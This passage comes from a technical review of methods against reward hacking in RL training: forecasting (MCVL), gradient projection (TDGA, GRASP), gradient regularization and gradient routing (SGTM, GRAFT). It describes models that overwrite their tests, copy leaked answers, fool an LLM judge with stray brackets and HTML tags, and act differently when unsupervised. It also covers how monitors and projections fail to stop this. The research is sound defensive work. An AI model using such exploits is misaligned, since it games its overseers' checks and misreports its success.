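These experiments don't test GRIFT itself, which avoids one of the problems by removing the gradient's size. Fluency could still affect its fingerprints, because a model that copies a leaked answer may assign unusually high probability to its response. Wang, Pham and colleagues compared response lengths but not fluency, so GRIFT's clusters might partly separate predictable responses from less predictable ones. That would help on tasks with leaked answers but perhaps not elsewhere.

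Nautiyal found a more consistent signal in single tokens. The gradient of the planted word alone aligned with the target in all three runs, with cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.30, provided he built the target from places where the word occurred in real responses. Averaging over a whole response diluted this signal with the gradients of hundreds of other tokens. Averaging may also dilute the signal from a program that overwrites its test, since the hack can occupy two lines of a long answer. Fingerprints of short passages might work better for such hacks.

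### Forecasting what an experience would teach

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) judge an experience by the policy it leads to. Their agents are small neural networks that move through grid worlds or control simulated robots, not language models. Each agent stores its experiences, called transitions, in a buffer and learns from random samples of them. A transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent's Q-function estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state.

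Training starts with transitions that contain no hacks. From these, the agent learns its Q-function and a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action. When a later reward differs from the prediction by more than a set threshold, MCVL checks the transition before storing it:

1. It makes two copies of the agent.
2. It trains both for the same number of steps, one on the existing buffer and the other with the new transition added to every batch.
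3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and estimates how much total reward each would earn.
4. It stores the transition if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the transition and ends the episode.

The estimate for a run of n steps is

G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

The sum runs from t = 0 to n − 1, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. R is the agent's current reward model and Q is its current Q-function. Both are frozen during the comparison, so the suspicious reward trains one of the copies but does not influence the score.

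In the Box Moving task, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards. The agent gets 5 points whenever it presses a certain cell, but pressing it repeatedly pushes the box down. The copy that learns from this reward keeps returning to the cell. The reward model was trained when the cell gave no points, so it gives this policy a low score and MCVL rejects the transition. In a variant where collecting the 5 points doesn't interfere with moving the box up, MCVL accepted every transition and learned the best policy.

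Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the estimated return of each policy is within ε of its true return, MCVL rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The factor of 2 arises because each of the two estimates can be wrong by up to ε. An accepted transition can still lower the true return by up to 2ε, and the guarantee does not limit the total loss over many transitions.

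The error in the estimate is at most

ε ≤ [(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)] · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the Q-function. With the default grid-world settings of γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this comes to about 15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q. Small errors in the reward model matter most, because they build up over the run. In practice, the two copies share many of the same errors, which partly cancel when MCVL compares them.

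### Seven environments and a frozen reward model

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three robot simulations, with ten runs of each.

| Environment | Available hack |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | Press a cell that pays 5 points but pushes the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is watching |
| Tomato Watering | Step on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
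| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch that makes unwanted rocks pay 10 points each |
| Reacher | Hold a robot arm in a hidden region for 50 points |
| Ant | Run with hard impacts that make a faulty sensor add reward |
| HalfCheetah | Run with the front end so low that a speed sensor misreads |

Ordinary agents learned to hack, while MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven environments. In Tomato Watering, MCVL could avoid the hack only when its simulated runs showed the real state of the tomatoes. Scoring normally used the true dynamics in the other environments too. A learned simulator also worked in Box Moving, the only task where the researchers tried one.

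Much of the protection may come from the clean starting data. The researchers froze the reward model after this first stage and trained the agent on its predictions instead of the observed rewards, without rejecting any transitions. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven environments. In Absent Supervisor, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model and its true performance collapsed, while MCVL still did well. Tomato Watering was the other exception, but the comparison is unfair because only MCVL had access to the real state.

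Without clean data, MCVL did no better than an ordinary agent in Box Moving. Some runs avoided hacking after only 100 training steps on clean data, and all did after 300.

Discarding rejected transitions in Box Moving worked better than storing them with a large negative reward. The penalised transitions stopped the forecast copies from learning the hack, so later comparisons could no longer be used to predict what a new hacking transition would lead to. Wong and colleagues found that penalties usually suppressed hacking better than screening, but their monitor evaluated each rollout directly instead of relying on a forecast.

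Forecasting made training 1.8 times slower in Reacher, 3.0 times slower in Ant and 4.2 times slower in HalfCheetah. A single check in HalfCheetah takes 20,000 training updates and 200,000 simulated steps. The total computation stays manageable because MCVL checks only transitions with surprising rewards.

### When forecasts fail

Opryshko and colleagues describe several ways MCVL let hacks through. One was forecasting too few training steps. After a single update the policy has barely changed, so the two copies score almost the same. By the time one update changes the agent's behaviour, the Q-function and reward model already favour the hack. Longer forecasts solved this problem. Forecasts that were only somewhat too short slowed hacking but didn't prevent it.

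An early version compared the current agent with a copy trained with the new transition. The copy sometimes scored higher only because it had trained for longer, which made a hack look beneficial. Training a second copy for the same time without the transition, as a counterfactual, removed this error.

MCVL also sometimes missed a second hack in the same episode after discarding the first hacking transition. The buffer no longer contained the steps leading from the start of the episode to the second hack, so the forecast copy couldn't learn how to reach it. MCVL now ends the episode after every rejection. A developer training a language model might similarly have to discard everything that follows a hack in a long task.

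Short scoring runs could also favour hacks, because a policy that doesn't hack may have to pass through several unrewarding states before it reaches a good one. Unfamiliar observations were another problem. In Absent Supervisor, increasing the supervisors from one to ten changed only how the environment looked, but it made the reward model less accurate and MCVL's rejections less reliable.

### What a developer would have to know beforehand

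GRIFT needs hacks and honest responses to form separate groups, with enough of each for clustering to find them. It also needs 16 examples from each group that show which group has more hacks. Nobody has to describe the loophole beforehand, but the expert must see some sign of it in the text. If every hack in the sample looked honest, GRIFT could still separate the groups, but the expert couldn't tell which to discard.

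MCVL works only if the agent's current value estimate gives a low score to a policy that hacks. The MCVL paper's example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. If the reward model has already learned that the bonuses are valuable, MCVL will accept transitions that lead to more circling.

In the LeetCode task, screening with perfect labels missed correct solutions that also overwrote the test. Forecasting could in principle catch these solutions by predicting that training on them leads to a policy that hacks. GRIFT might also group them with the hacks if overwriting the test affects the gradient strongly enough. Neither method has been tried on such solutions.

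Forecasting would take much more compute for a language model. If each forecast took 50 updates, checking ten suspicious rollouts separately would require 1,000 extra updates to decide which ones to include in one real update. The developer would also need a reward model that scores overwritten tests below honest failures, and training directly on that model's scores would take far less compute. Forecasting is worth the extra compute only when a reward model can correctly compare two policies but is too flawed to train on directly, as in Absent Supervisor.

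## Restricting the direction of the gradient

A single rollout can contain both useful work and a hack. Training on a correct LeetCode solution that also overwrites the test pushes the model towards both better programming and overwriting tests, and a developer who can only keep or discard the rollout gets both effects or neither. Gradient projection is meant to separate them by removing the part of the update that lies along a chosen direction. Gradient regularization is a looser alternative that steers training away from places where the reward rises steeply, without specifying a direction to remove.

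### Two kinds of projection

One form of projection removes a direction that the developer associates with hacking. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, and g is the gradient, the new gradient is

g′ = g − (g · d) d

The dot product g · d measures how far the gradient points along d, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

The other form keeps only directions that the developer trusts. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the trusted directions, the new gradient is

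g′ = UUᵀg

Here Uᵀg contains the gradient's components along the trusted directions. Multiplying by U turns these components back into an update that keeps only the part of the gradient inside the trusted subspace.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Increasing the first improves honest solving, and increasing the second makes hacking more likely. If a batch produces the gradient (3, 4), removing its component along the hack direction (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). Keeping only the component along the honest direction (1, 0) gives the same result.

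An error in the estimated direction can remove honest learning or leave much of the push towards hacking in place. If the developer takes the hack direction to be (0.6, 0.8), then g · d is 5 and the projection removes the whole gradient, including all the honest learning. If the developer takes the trusted direction to be (0.8, 0.6), projecting the gradient onto it gives (3.84, 2.88), which still contains 72% of the original push towards hacking.

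In a real model, the two forms also differ greatly in how much they restrict the gradient. A weight matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns has 4 million entries, so its gradient has 4 million independent directions. Removing one leaves 3,999,999, and the model can still learn a hack that nobody anticipated. Keeping only a few directions blocks nearly all the others, including any the model needs to learn skills that the trusted examples didn't cover.

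### Finding trusted directions in clean examples

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tested the trusted form. Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), begins with a small number of supervised training steps on clean examples. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a matrix of changes, ΔW, for each weight matrix in the model. A singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into simple parts:

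ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is the input pattern that triggers the change, u is the direction in which the output moves, and the singular value σ is the strength of the change. Deng and colleagues keep the output directions u of the K strongest parts and call the space they span the trusted subspace. They tried K = 1, 5 and 10.

During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient G of each weight matrix with

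G′ = UΛUᵀG

The diagonal matrix Λ weights each trusted direction by its singular value divided by the sum of all K singular values. If K is 3 and the singular values are 6, 3 and 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the update favours the directions that dominated clean training. If K is 1, the only weight is 1, and the formula reduces to UUᵀG.

The restriction applies only to outputs. In the 2,000-by-2,000 matrix, K = 1 still leaves 2,000 numbers free to change, because the model can learn which inputs should trigger the one permitted output direction. The restriction would not block a hack that needs the same output direction in response to a different input.

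The idea came from measuring how the direction of weight updates changes during training. The researchers took the total change in the weights by step 20 and by step 80, and compared the strongest output direction of each. In a clean run, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) across nearly all types of weight matrix. In a run where the model learned to hack, it averaged about 0.6 (53 degrees), and in some layers it fell below 0.1, nearly a right angle. The gap was similar when they compared the five strongest directions.

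Under ordinary training on this task, the model was hacking heavily by about step 50, so the comparison covers the switch from solving problems to exploiting the loophole. Any large change in behaviour might change the direction of the updates this much. The measurement shows that hacking and the change of direction occurred together, but not that the change causes hacking or reliably signals it.

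### How long the projection held

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 BigMath problems with the leaked-answer loophole that Wang, Joshi and colleagues had used. They measured the true reward on held-out problems without the loophole. Besides ordinary reinforcement learning, they tested gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which also favours solutions where small parameter changes have little effect.

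| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| TDGA, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The table ends too early to show that the protection was temporary. The reported batch sizes imply about 95 steps per pass, so the last column ends near step 190. With K = 5 and K = 10, the model stayed free of hacking only until about step 200. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps, so the projection made hacking take about four times as long.

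With K = 1, the proxy reward did not reach the hacking level within 400 steps. The tighter restriction may have prevented hacking or only delayed it for longer, and distinguishing the two would require a longer run. It lowered the peak true reward on this task only slightly, from 0.541 with K = 10 to 0.522.

Some of the delay may be unrelated to the trusted directions, because restricting updates to any small subspace might slow the discovery of a shortcut. A control with randomly chosen directions would test this, but Deng and colleagues report none. The true reward stayed above 0.5, which suggests that the projection did not simply stop the model from learning. But the table omits the untrained model's score, so we can't tell how much of that reward came from training.

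It is also unclear how much data and computation the method needs, because the paper doesn't give the number of clean examples or supervised steps. The developer needs enough verified solutions to estimate directions for every weight matrix, and enough computation for the decompositions. The baselines don't use clean examples. A developer who has them could also mix them into training directly, and a comparison with that simpler option would show whether the projection makes better use of them.

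Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. It covers one 3-billion-parameter model and one loophole, and they report no repeats with different random seeds. The gap between about 0.5 and zero after two passes is probably too large to be noise, but the step at which hacking begins could easily vary from run to run.

### Removing a direction linked to unwanted behaviour

A limited search found no controlled experiment that projects gradients away from a hack direction during reinforcement learning. *Steering RL Training* noted in December 2025 that related methods had shown promise in supervised fine-tuning but that researchers had done less work on reinforcement learning.

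The closest evidence therefore comes from supervised training. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their method, GRASP, trains the model twice. After an ordinary round of fine-tuning, they decompose the change in each weight matrix and record the strongest input direction v and output direction u. They then discard the trained model, start again from the original, and project every gradient:

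G′ = G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ

This removes one pattern of change per weight matrix and leaves all the others.

The method needs no labels, but it relies on the unwanted trait being the strongest part of the update. The argument is that every example carries the trait, so its pushes add up along one direction, while the pushes from a varied task spread over many. Leaving out sampling noise, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the overlap between the recorded direction and the true one is at least

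1 − 2m / (a√r)

where a is the average size of the trait's push, m is the size of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads evenly. If the trait's push is five times larger and the task covers 16 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9. If the two are equally large and the task covers four, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code and compared several ways of preventing the wider misalignment. The table shows how many of the coherent answers were misaligned. The task score is the share of held-out prompts on which the model wrote insecure code, the skill it was supposed to learn.

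| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Activation ablation, labelled directions, two versions | 0.5% and 2.4% | 84.8% and 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, one pass | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

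The rows for the labelled direction are the most relevant to a developer who wants to flag a hack direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues computed that direction from the difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Projection suppressed misalignment for one pass through the data, but most of it had returned by the end of the second. The researchers attribute this to the model learning new directions that encode the same persona. GRASP did not fail this way during the three passes the experiment ran, so the quality of the direction evidently matters.

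*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* illustrates how a model could still learn a behaviour after one direction is removed from its gradients. Removing a misalignment direction taken from one fine-tuned model reduced misaligned behaviour in models fine-tuned on other datasets. Yet a minimal adapter trained to produce the same behaviour learned a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to the first. Subtracting the first direction from a gradient that points along the second would leave 99.9% of the gradient's length.

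### Projecting activations and projecting gradients

The activation-ablation rows in the table come from concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe it, CAFT removes a direction from the model's internal activations during training:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

The formula resembles the one for gradient projection, but h is what the model computes while processing text, and g is how training would change its weights. CAFT prevents the model from using the direction at all during training, even for legitimate purposes, while gradient projection leaves existing uses intact and prevents training from adding to them.

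In a test on bad medical advice with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, no method had both the lowest misalignment and the highest task score. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 2.7% misaligned answers to general questions. GRASP reduced this to 0.5% and matched ordinary fine-tuning's score of 2.28 out of 5 on the medical task. Ablating activations during training reduced misalignment only to 1.3%, but raised the task score to 2.85. Ablating them only after training reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the model refused 65 of 800 requests and the task score fell to 1.18.

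The choice between ablating activations and projecting gradients would probably matter more in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data. Ablating activations during sampling would change which attempts the model makes, so the model might stop producing hacks or some good solutions. Projecting gradients affects the attempts only later, through the updated weights.

Reinforcement learning also produces gradients that point away from hacking, for example when a hack fails or receives a penalty. The formula g − (g · d)d removes movement along d in both directions, so it blocks these updates too. A developer could avoid this by projecting only when g · d is positive. *SafeGrad* (2025), another method for supervised fine-tuning, similarly removes the conflicting component of the task gradient only when that gradient opposes a gradient for safe behaviour.

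The Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's update after the projection, which can change the update's direction. In the two-parameter example, Adam's first step would turn the trusted update (3.84, 2.88) into equal movement in both parameters, about 8 degrees off the trusted direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked for this in the medical experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the removed pattern's average share of the weight change was 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP, so little of the pattern returned. Deng and colleagues report no such check.

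A developer could adapt GRASP to reinforcement learning by letting one run learn to hack, recording the strongest directions of change, and restarting with those directions removed. But Deng and colleagues trust the strongest directions of clean training because they expect them to contain useful learning. If a model improves at the task while learning to hack, the strongest direction might contain both, and removing it could also remove much of the intended skill.

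### Steering towards flat regions

Gradient regularization avoids having to identify a direction. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that a hack is often a narrow peak in the proxy reward, where a small change in the response makes a large difference to the score. A judge that gives full marks to a wrong answer because of some odd formatting is an example. They discourage training from climbing such peaks by subtracting the squared length of the gradient from the expected reward J:

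maximise J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. Near the top of a peak, the gradient is roughly the peak's curvature times the distance from the top, so at the same distance, a peak with ten times the curvature incurs a hundred times the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, so the penalty works mainly by penalizing the approach to sharp ones.

The case for why this should keep the proxy reward accurate has three steps:

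1. Penalising large gradients favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the reward.
2. At a flat maximum, small changes to the model's responses also barely affect the proxy reward, so the model rarely produces two similar responses with very different scores.
3. If the true reward never changes sharply between similar responses, each such pair is an error in the proxy. Fewer pairs mean fewer errors of this kind.

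For the last step, Ackermann and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry loss, which measures how badly a reward model predicts which of two responses people prefer. They prove that the proxy's loss exceeds the true reward's by at least

2 · (s(K) − s(Lδ))² · P

Here P is the probability of drawing two responses that are within distance δ of each other but have proxy rewards that differ by more than K. Their true rewards can differ by at most Lδ. The logistic function s converts a difference in reward into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. If K is 3, Lδ is 1 and P is 0.1, the excess loss is at least about 0.01.

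This bound covers only errors at sharp peaks, so lowering it removes one source of error but does not limit the total error. The proof also assumes a Gaussian policy with continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

Computing the exact gradient of the penalty would take a lot of computation, so they estimate it. They calculate the ordinary gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, and calculate the gradient again on the same rollouts. They then divide the difference between the two gradients by the size of the move to estimate how quickly the gradient is changing. Reusing the rollouts keeps the extra computation small. In their runs on the MATH problems, the policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds.

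### Results against KL penalties

The usual protection is a KL penalty, but it also limits how much the model can learn. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on Qwen2.5 models. In AlpacaFarm, a general instruction-following task, the reward comes from a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, and the table shows the win rate against reference answers. On GSM8K, the reward comes from either an exact check or a small language-model judge, and the table shows the share of problems solved.

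| Task and model size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, exact check, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, exact check, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

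The clearest hacking occurred in the judge experiments. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored each response from 1 to 5 with access to the correct answer. Without regularization, the models learned to fool it with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew at about the time hacking began, as the theory predicts. Gradient regularization recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the smaller model's accuracy was still 15 points lower than with an exact check.

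Some of the other gains come from reducing reward hacking only in a loose sense. With an exact check on the harder MATH problems, the unregularized model's accuracy on the most difficult group fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest group stayed roughly the same. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the most difficult group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues interpret the unregularized result as the model optimizing for easy reward, though it involves no false solutions.

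They also found support for the theory in a summarization task, using reference resets, which periodically replace the KL penalty's reference model with the current model. Within each period, the gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's error eventually fell together. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, more than weakening the KL penalty alone did.

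The reward can also be flat around a hack, in which case the method might favor the hack. Ackermann and colleagues raise this possibility but say they know of no such reward. The LeetCode loophole looks like a possible example, because many different replacement tests earn full reward whatever the rest of the program does, while a genuine solution can fail because of one wrong character. If flatness across responses carries over to the parameters, the reward would be flatter around the hack than around the correct program.

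The leaked answers in BigMath may be similar, since copying an answer works with almost any derivation around it. Deng and colleagues found that gradient regularization slowed the collapse of the true reward there but didn't stop it. They don't report how they tuned it, so a stronger setting might have done better. The method's conference listing is titled *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the change from "prevents" to "mitigates" in the current version fits this result.

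### Whether the directions are separate and stay valid

Projection works only to the extent that useful learning and hacking move the parameters in different directions. Let c be the cosine similarity between the two directions. Removing the hack direction from an honest gradient eliminates a fraction c² of its progress, while keeping only the honest direction preserves a fraction c² of a hack gradient's effect. Both fractions are 25% at a similarity of 0.5 and 81% at 0.9, where neither form of projection helps much.

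Nobody has measured this overlap for correct solutions that overwrite their own tests. If overwriting has its own direction, projection could remove it and preserve the programming skill, which neither keeping nor discarding the rollout can do. But projection applies to every rollout, so a poor estimate of the direction damages the updates from honest attempts throughout the batch, including those a monitor would not have flagged.

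Directions also change as the model learns. Even in the three-outcome toy policy, the direction that raises hacking fastest turns by 38 degrees as the odds of hack to success to failure shift from 3 : 1 : 4 to 3 : 4 : 1. Deng and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate for a real model. In the clean run, the directions at steps 20 and 80 have a similarity of 0.8, so restricting updates to the step-20 direction would preserve about 64% of a push along the step-80 direction. In the hacking run, the similarity is about 0.6, and about 36% would be preserved. A frozen direction would therefore slow hacking more than honest learning without blocking it, which is consistent with a delay. This estimate is only suggestive, because TDGA takes its directions from supervised training, and Deng and colleagues don't report how closely those match the directions in either run.

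Any part of a hack's gradient that remains after the projection can make hacking more common from one batch to the next, as can hacks that a screen misses.

Re-estimating the directions during training could help, and Deng and colleagues mention early positive results from this. If the new directions come from clean examples, the developer has to repeat the supervised steps each time. If they come from recent reinforcement-learning updates, a hack that the model has already begun to learn despite the restriction could become part of the trusted subspace.

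## How gradient routing confines learning to removable parameters

In gradient routing, the developer chooses in advance which parameters suspected hacks can change, then removes those parameters after training. The method doesn't need the directions that gradient projection relies on, which may overlap and which shift as the model learns. It began as a way to remove knowledge from models trained on fixed datasets, and much of its design comes from that work.

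### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method as a change to backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards from the loss through the network. They attach a multiplier α to each connection and let it differ between training examples. If D(v) is the routed derivative of the loss with respect to v, the output of some part of the network, then

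D(v) = Σ α(v, u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over every part u that takes v as an input. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting one to 0 stops the gradient from passing along that connection. The multipliers apply only in the backward pass, so each example still runs through the whole network and its loss stays the same. But the example can change only the parameters that its gradient reaches.

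Their procedure for removing knowledge from a language model has three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new, randomly initialised neurons to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model on all the data, but on selected words in the unwanted examples, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero. The new neurons then do most of the learning from those words.
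3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on wanted data to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the data. When all of these stories were labeled, filtering them out and retraining from scratch gave the result that was hardest to undo. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data they had routed.

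### A gridworld with a part-time supervisor

The 2024 experiment closest to reward hacking used a network of only 273,000 parameters. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid, where it should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The diamond's square and the ghost's square are each under oversight with a fixed probability, and the supervisor can tell which one the agent reached only if that square is under oversight. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to behave differently around those that are not.

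The agent's network has two subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that mixes their outputs. Reaching either the diamond or the ghost earns one point. If the agent ends on an overseen square, the update changes only the expert for that kind of square, and the gate learns to favour that expert. In all other episodes, the update changes the whole network. After training, the researchers switch off the ghost expert so that only the diamond expert controls the agent.

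They compared this with two simpler methods. One discarded every episode whose ending the supervisor couldn't identify, and its agents never learned the task. The other used all the episodes and gave −1 for reaching an overseen ghost and +1 for reaching any diamond or any other ghost. Its agents learned to avoid ghosts where there was oversight and to head for nearby ghosts elsewhere. The routed agent had some success with as little as 1% oversight, and at 5% it did about as well as the other methods did at 30%.

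The ordinary filter probably failed because it kept only episodes that ended on overseen squares, so the agent had no training in reaching the others. Too little data doesn't fully explain the failure, because the agent did eventually learn when the researchers gave a filter access to every ending but kept only as many episodes as the oversight level implied.

Cloud and colleagues caution that the setting is narrow and that the method requires the policy to behave coherently after ablation. This was easier to achieve in the gridworld, where each expert can steer the agent by itself. A language model that has always run with some extra neurons may not work properly without them.

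### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues use the term *absorption* for how gradient routing seems to confine learning even when some examples are unlabelled. Training on the labelled examples builds features in the removable part of the network. Those features also reduce the error on related unlabelled examples, so the other parameters have less to correct and the same features don't form there.

This requires both parts of the network to run together, as a toy model with two adjustable numbers shows. Suppose the model's output is r + f, where r is the retained part and f the removable part, and every unwanted example pulls the output towards 1. Labelled examples change only f, while unlabelled ones change both equally. If 80% of the examples have labels, f grows five times as fast as r. When the output reaches 1, f is 5/6 and r is 1/6, so deleting f leaves a sixth of the unwanted behaviour.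 A filter with the same labels deletes 80% of the examples, but the other 20% can still train the output to 1.

DEMix, an earlier design, gives each kind of data its own expert and runs only one expert at a time. In the forest-story experiment, deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories unless every story had a label. This happened because the other expert had learned the unlabelled forest stories by itself.

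Cloud and colleagues also found that routing can affect more than the examples they chose. In a 303-million-parameter model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the internal representation. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This is weaker evidence of absorption, since related words tend to have similar representations in any language model.

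### Mislabelled data in larger models

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) revised the method and measured how well it works with bad labels. Its version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), runs backpropagation normally and then sets the gradients of the protected parameters to zero. The 2024 version instead blocked gradients at the network's activations. This changed the gradients that reached earlier layers, and it still let unwanted examples update the matrices that carry each layer's output back to the rest of the model.

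SGTM also sorts the training data into three groups. Clearly unwanted examples update only the removable parameters. Uncertain examples update all parameters. Some clearly harmless examples train the model with the removable parameters switched off, so that the remaining parameters learn to work without them.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They varied how much of the Spanish text was unlabeled. With filtering, the model learned a good deal of Spanish even when only a small share was unlabeled. SGTM's protection declined more slowly as the unlabeled share grew, but it made the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

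They also measured *leakage*, which compares how much the model learned from Spanish text the labels missed with how much it would have learned from the same text in ordinary training. In one run, the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens. After ablation, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. By this definition, filtering always has a leakage of 100%, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish had no label, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

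In other runs, the researchers varied false positives as well as missed examples. When recall was below 100%, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering across most of the range, especially when recall was between 40% and 80%. SGTM did worse than filtering in English, but the gap was largest when the labels were nearly perfect and shrank as they got worse. Routing is therefore most useful when the monitor misses many examples, and is unlikely to beat filtering when the monitor misses none.

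Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by turning off the masks in a trained model and measuring how strongly each new example would update each group of parameters. Spanish text mostly updated the removable parameters, and English text mostly updated the retained ones. But the retained parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

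Another experiment tested SGTM with realistic labelling errors by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled whole articles, so articles about other subjects could still contain biology. At the same level of general knowledge, the SGTM model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM used up the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute. Relearning the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for the stricter filter, compared with 50 after an unlearning method was applied to the finished model.

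Anthropic has since developed a related method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, which uses one training run to approximate several models, each trained on differently filtered data. But all these language-model experiments used fixed datasets, where missed examples can't become more frequent during training, as missed hacks can in reinforcement learning.

### One training step in GRAFT

Ward and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning and called the result Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT). They start from a trained language model and freeze its parameters. Each layer of the model contains a block of neurons called an MLP, and they add the retain and forget adapters alongside it:

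output = MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

Here x is the block's input, g_R is the retain adapter and g_F is the forget adapter. Each adapter is a small MLP, with 64 neurons per layer in the 8-billion-parameter model. Together the adapters add about 0.7% to the model's size. Their output weights start at zero, so adding them doesn't initially change the model's behavior.

A training step then runs as follows:

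1. With both adapters on, the model generates rollouts for the target task, the one with the loophole.
2. With only the retain adapter on, it generates a smaller number of rollouts in an anchor environment.
3. The monitor flags suspected hacks among the target rollouts.
4. The algorithm computes advantages from the unchanged rewards.
5. It computes a separate gradient for each adapter, using the weights in the table, and updates both.

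| Rollout | Adapters switched on | Weight in retain update | Weight in forget update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, unflagged | Both | 1 | 1 |
| Target, flagged | Both | 0 | 2 |
| Anchor | Retain only | 1 | 0 |

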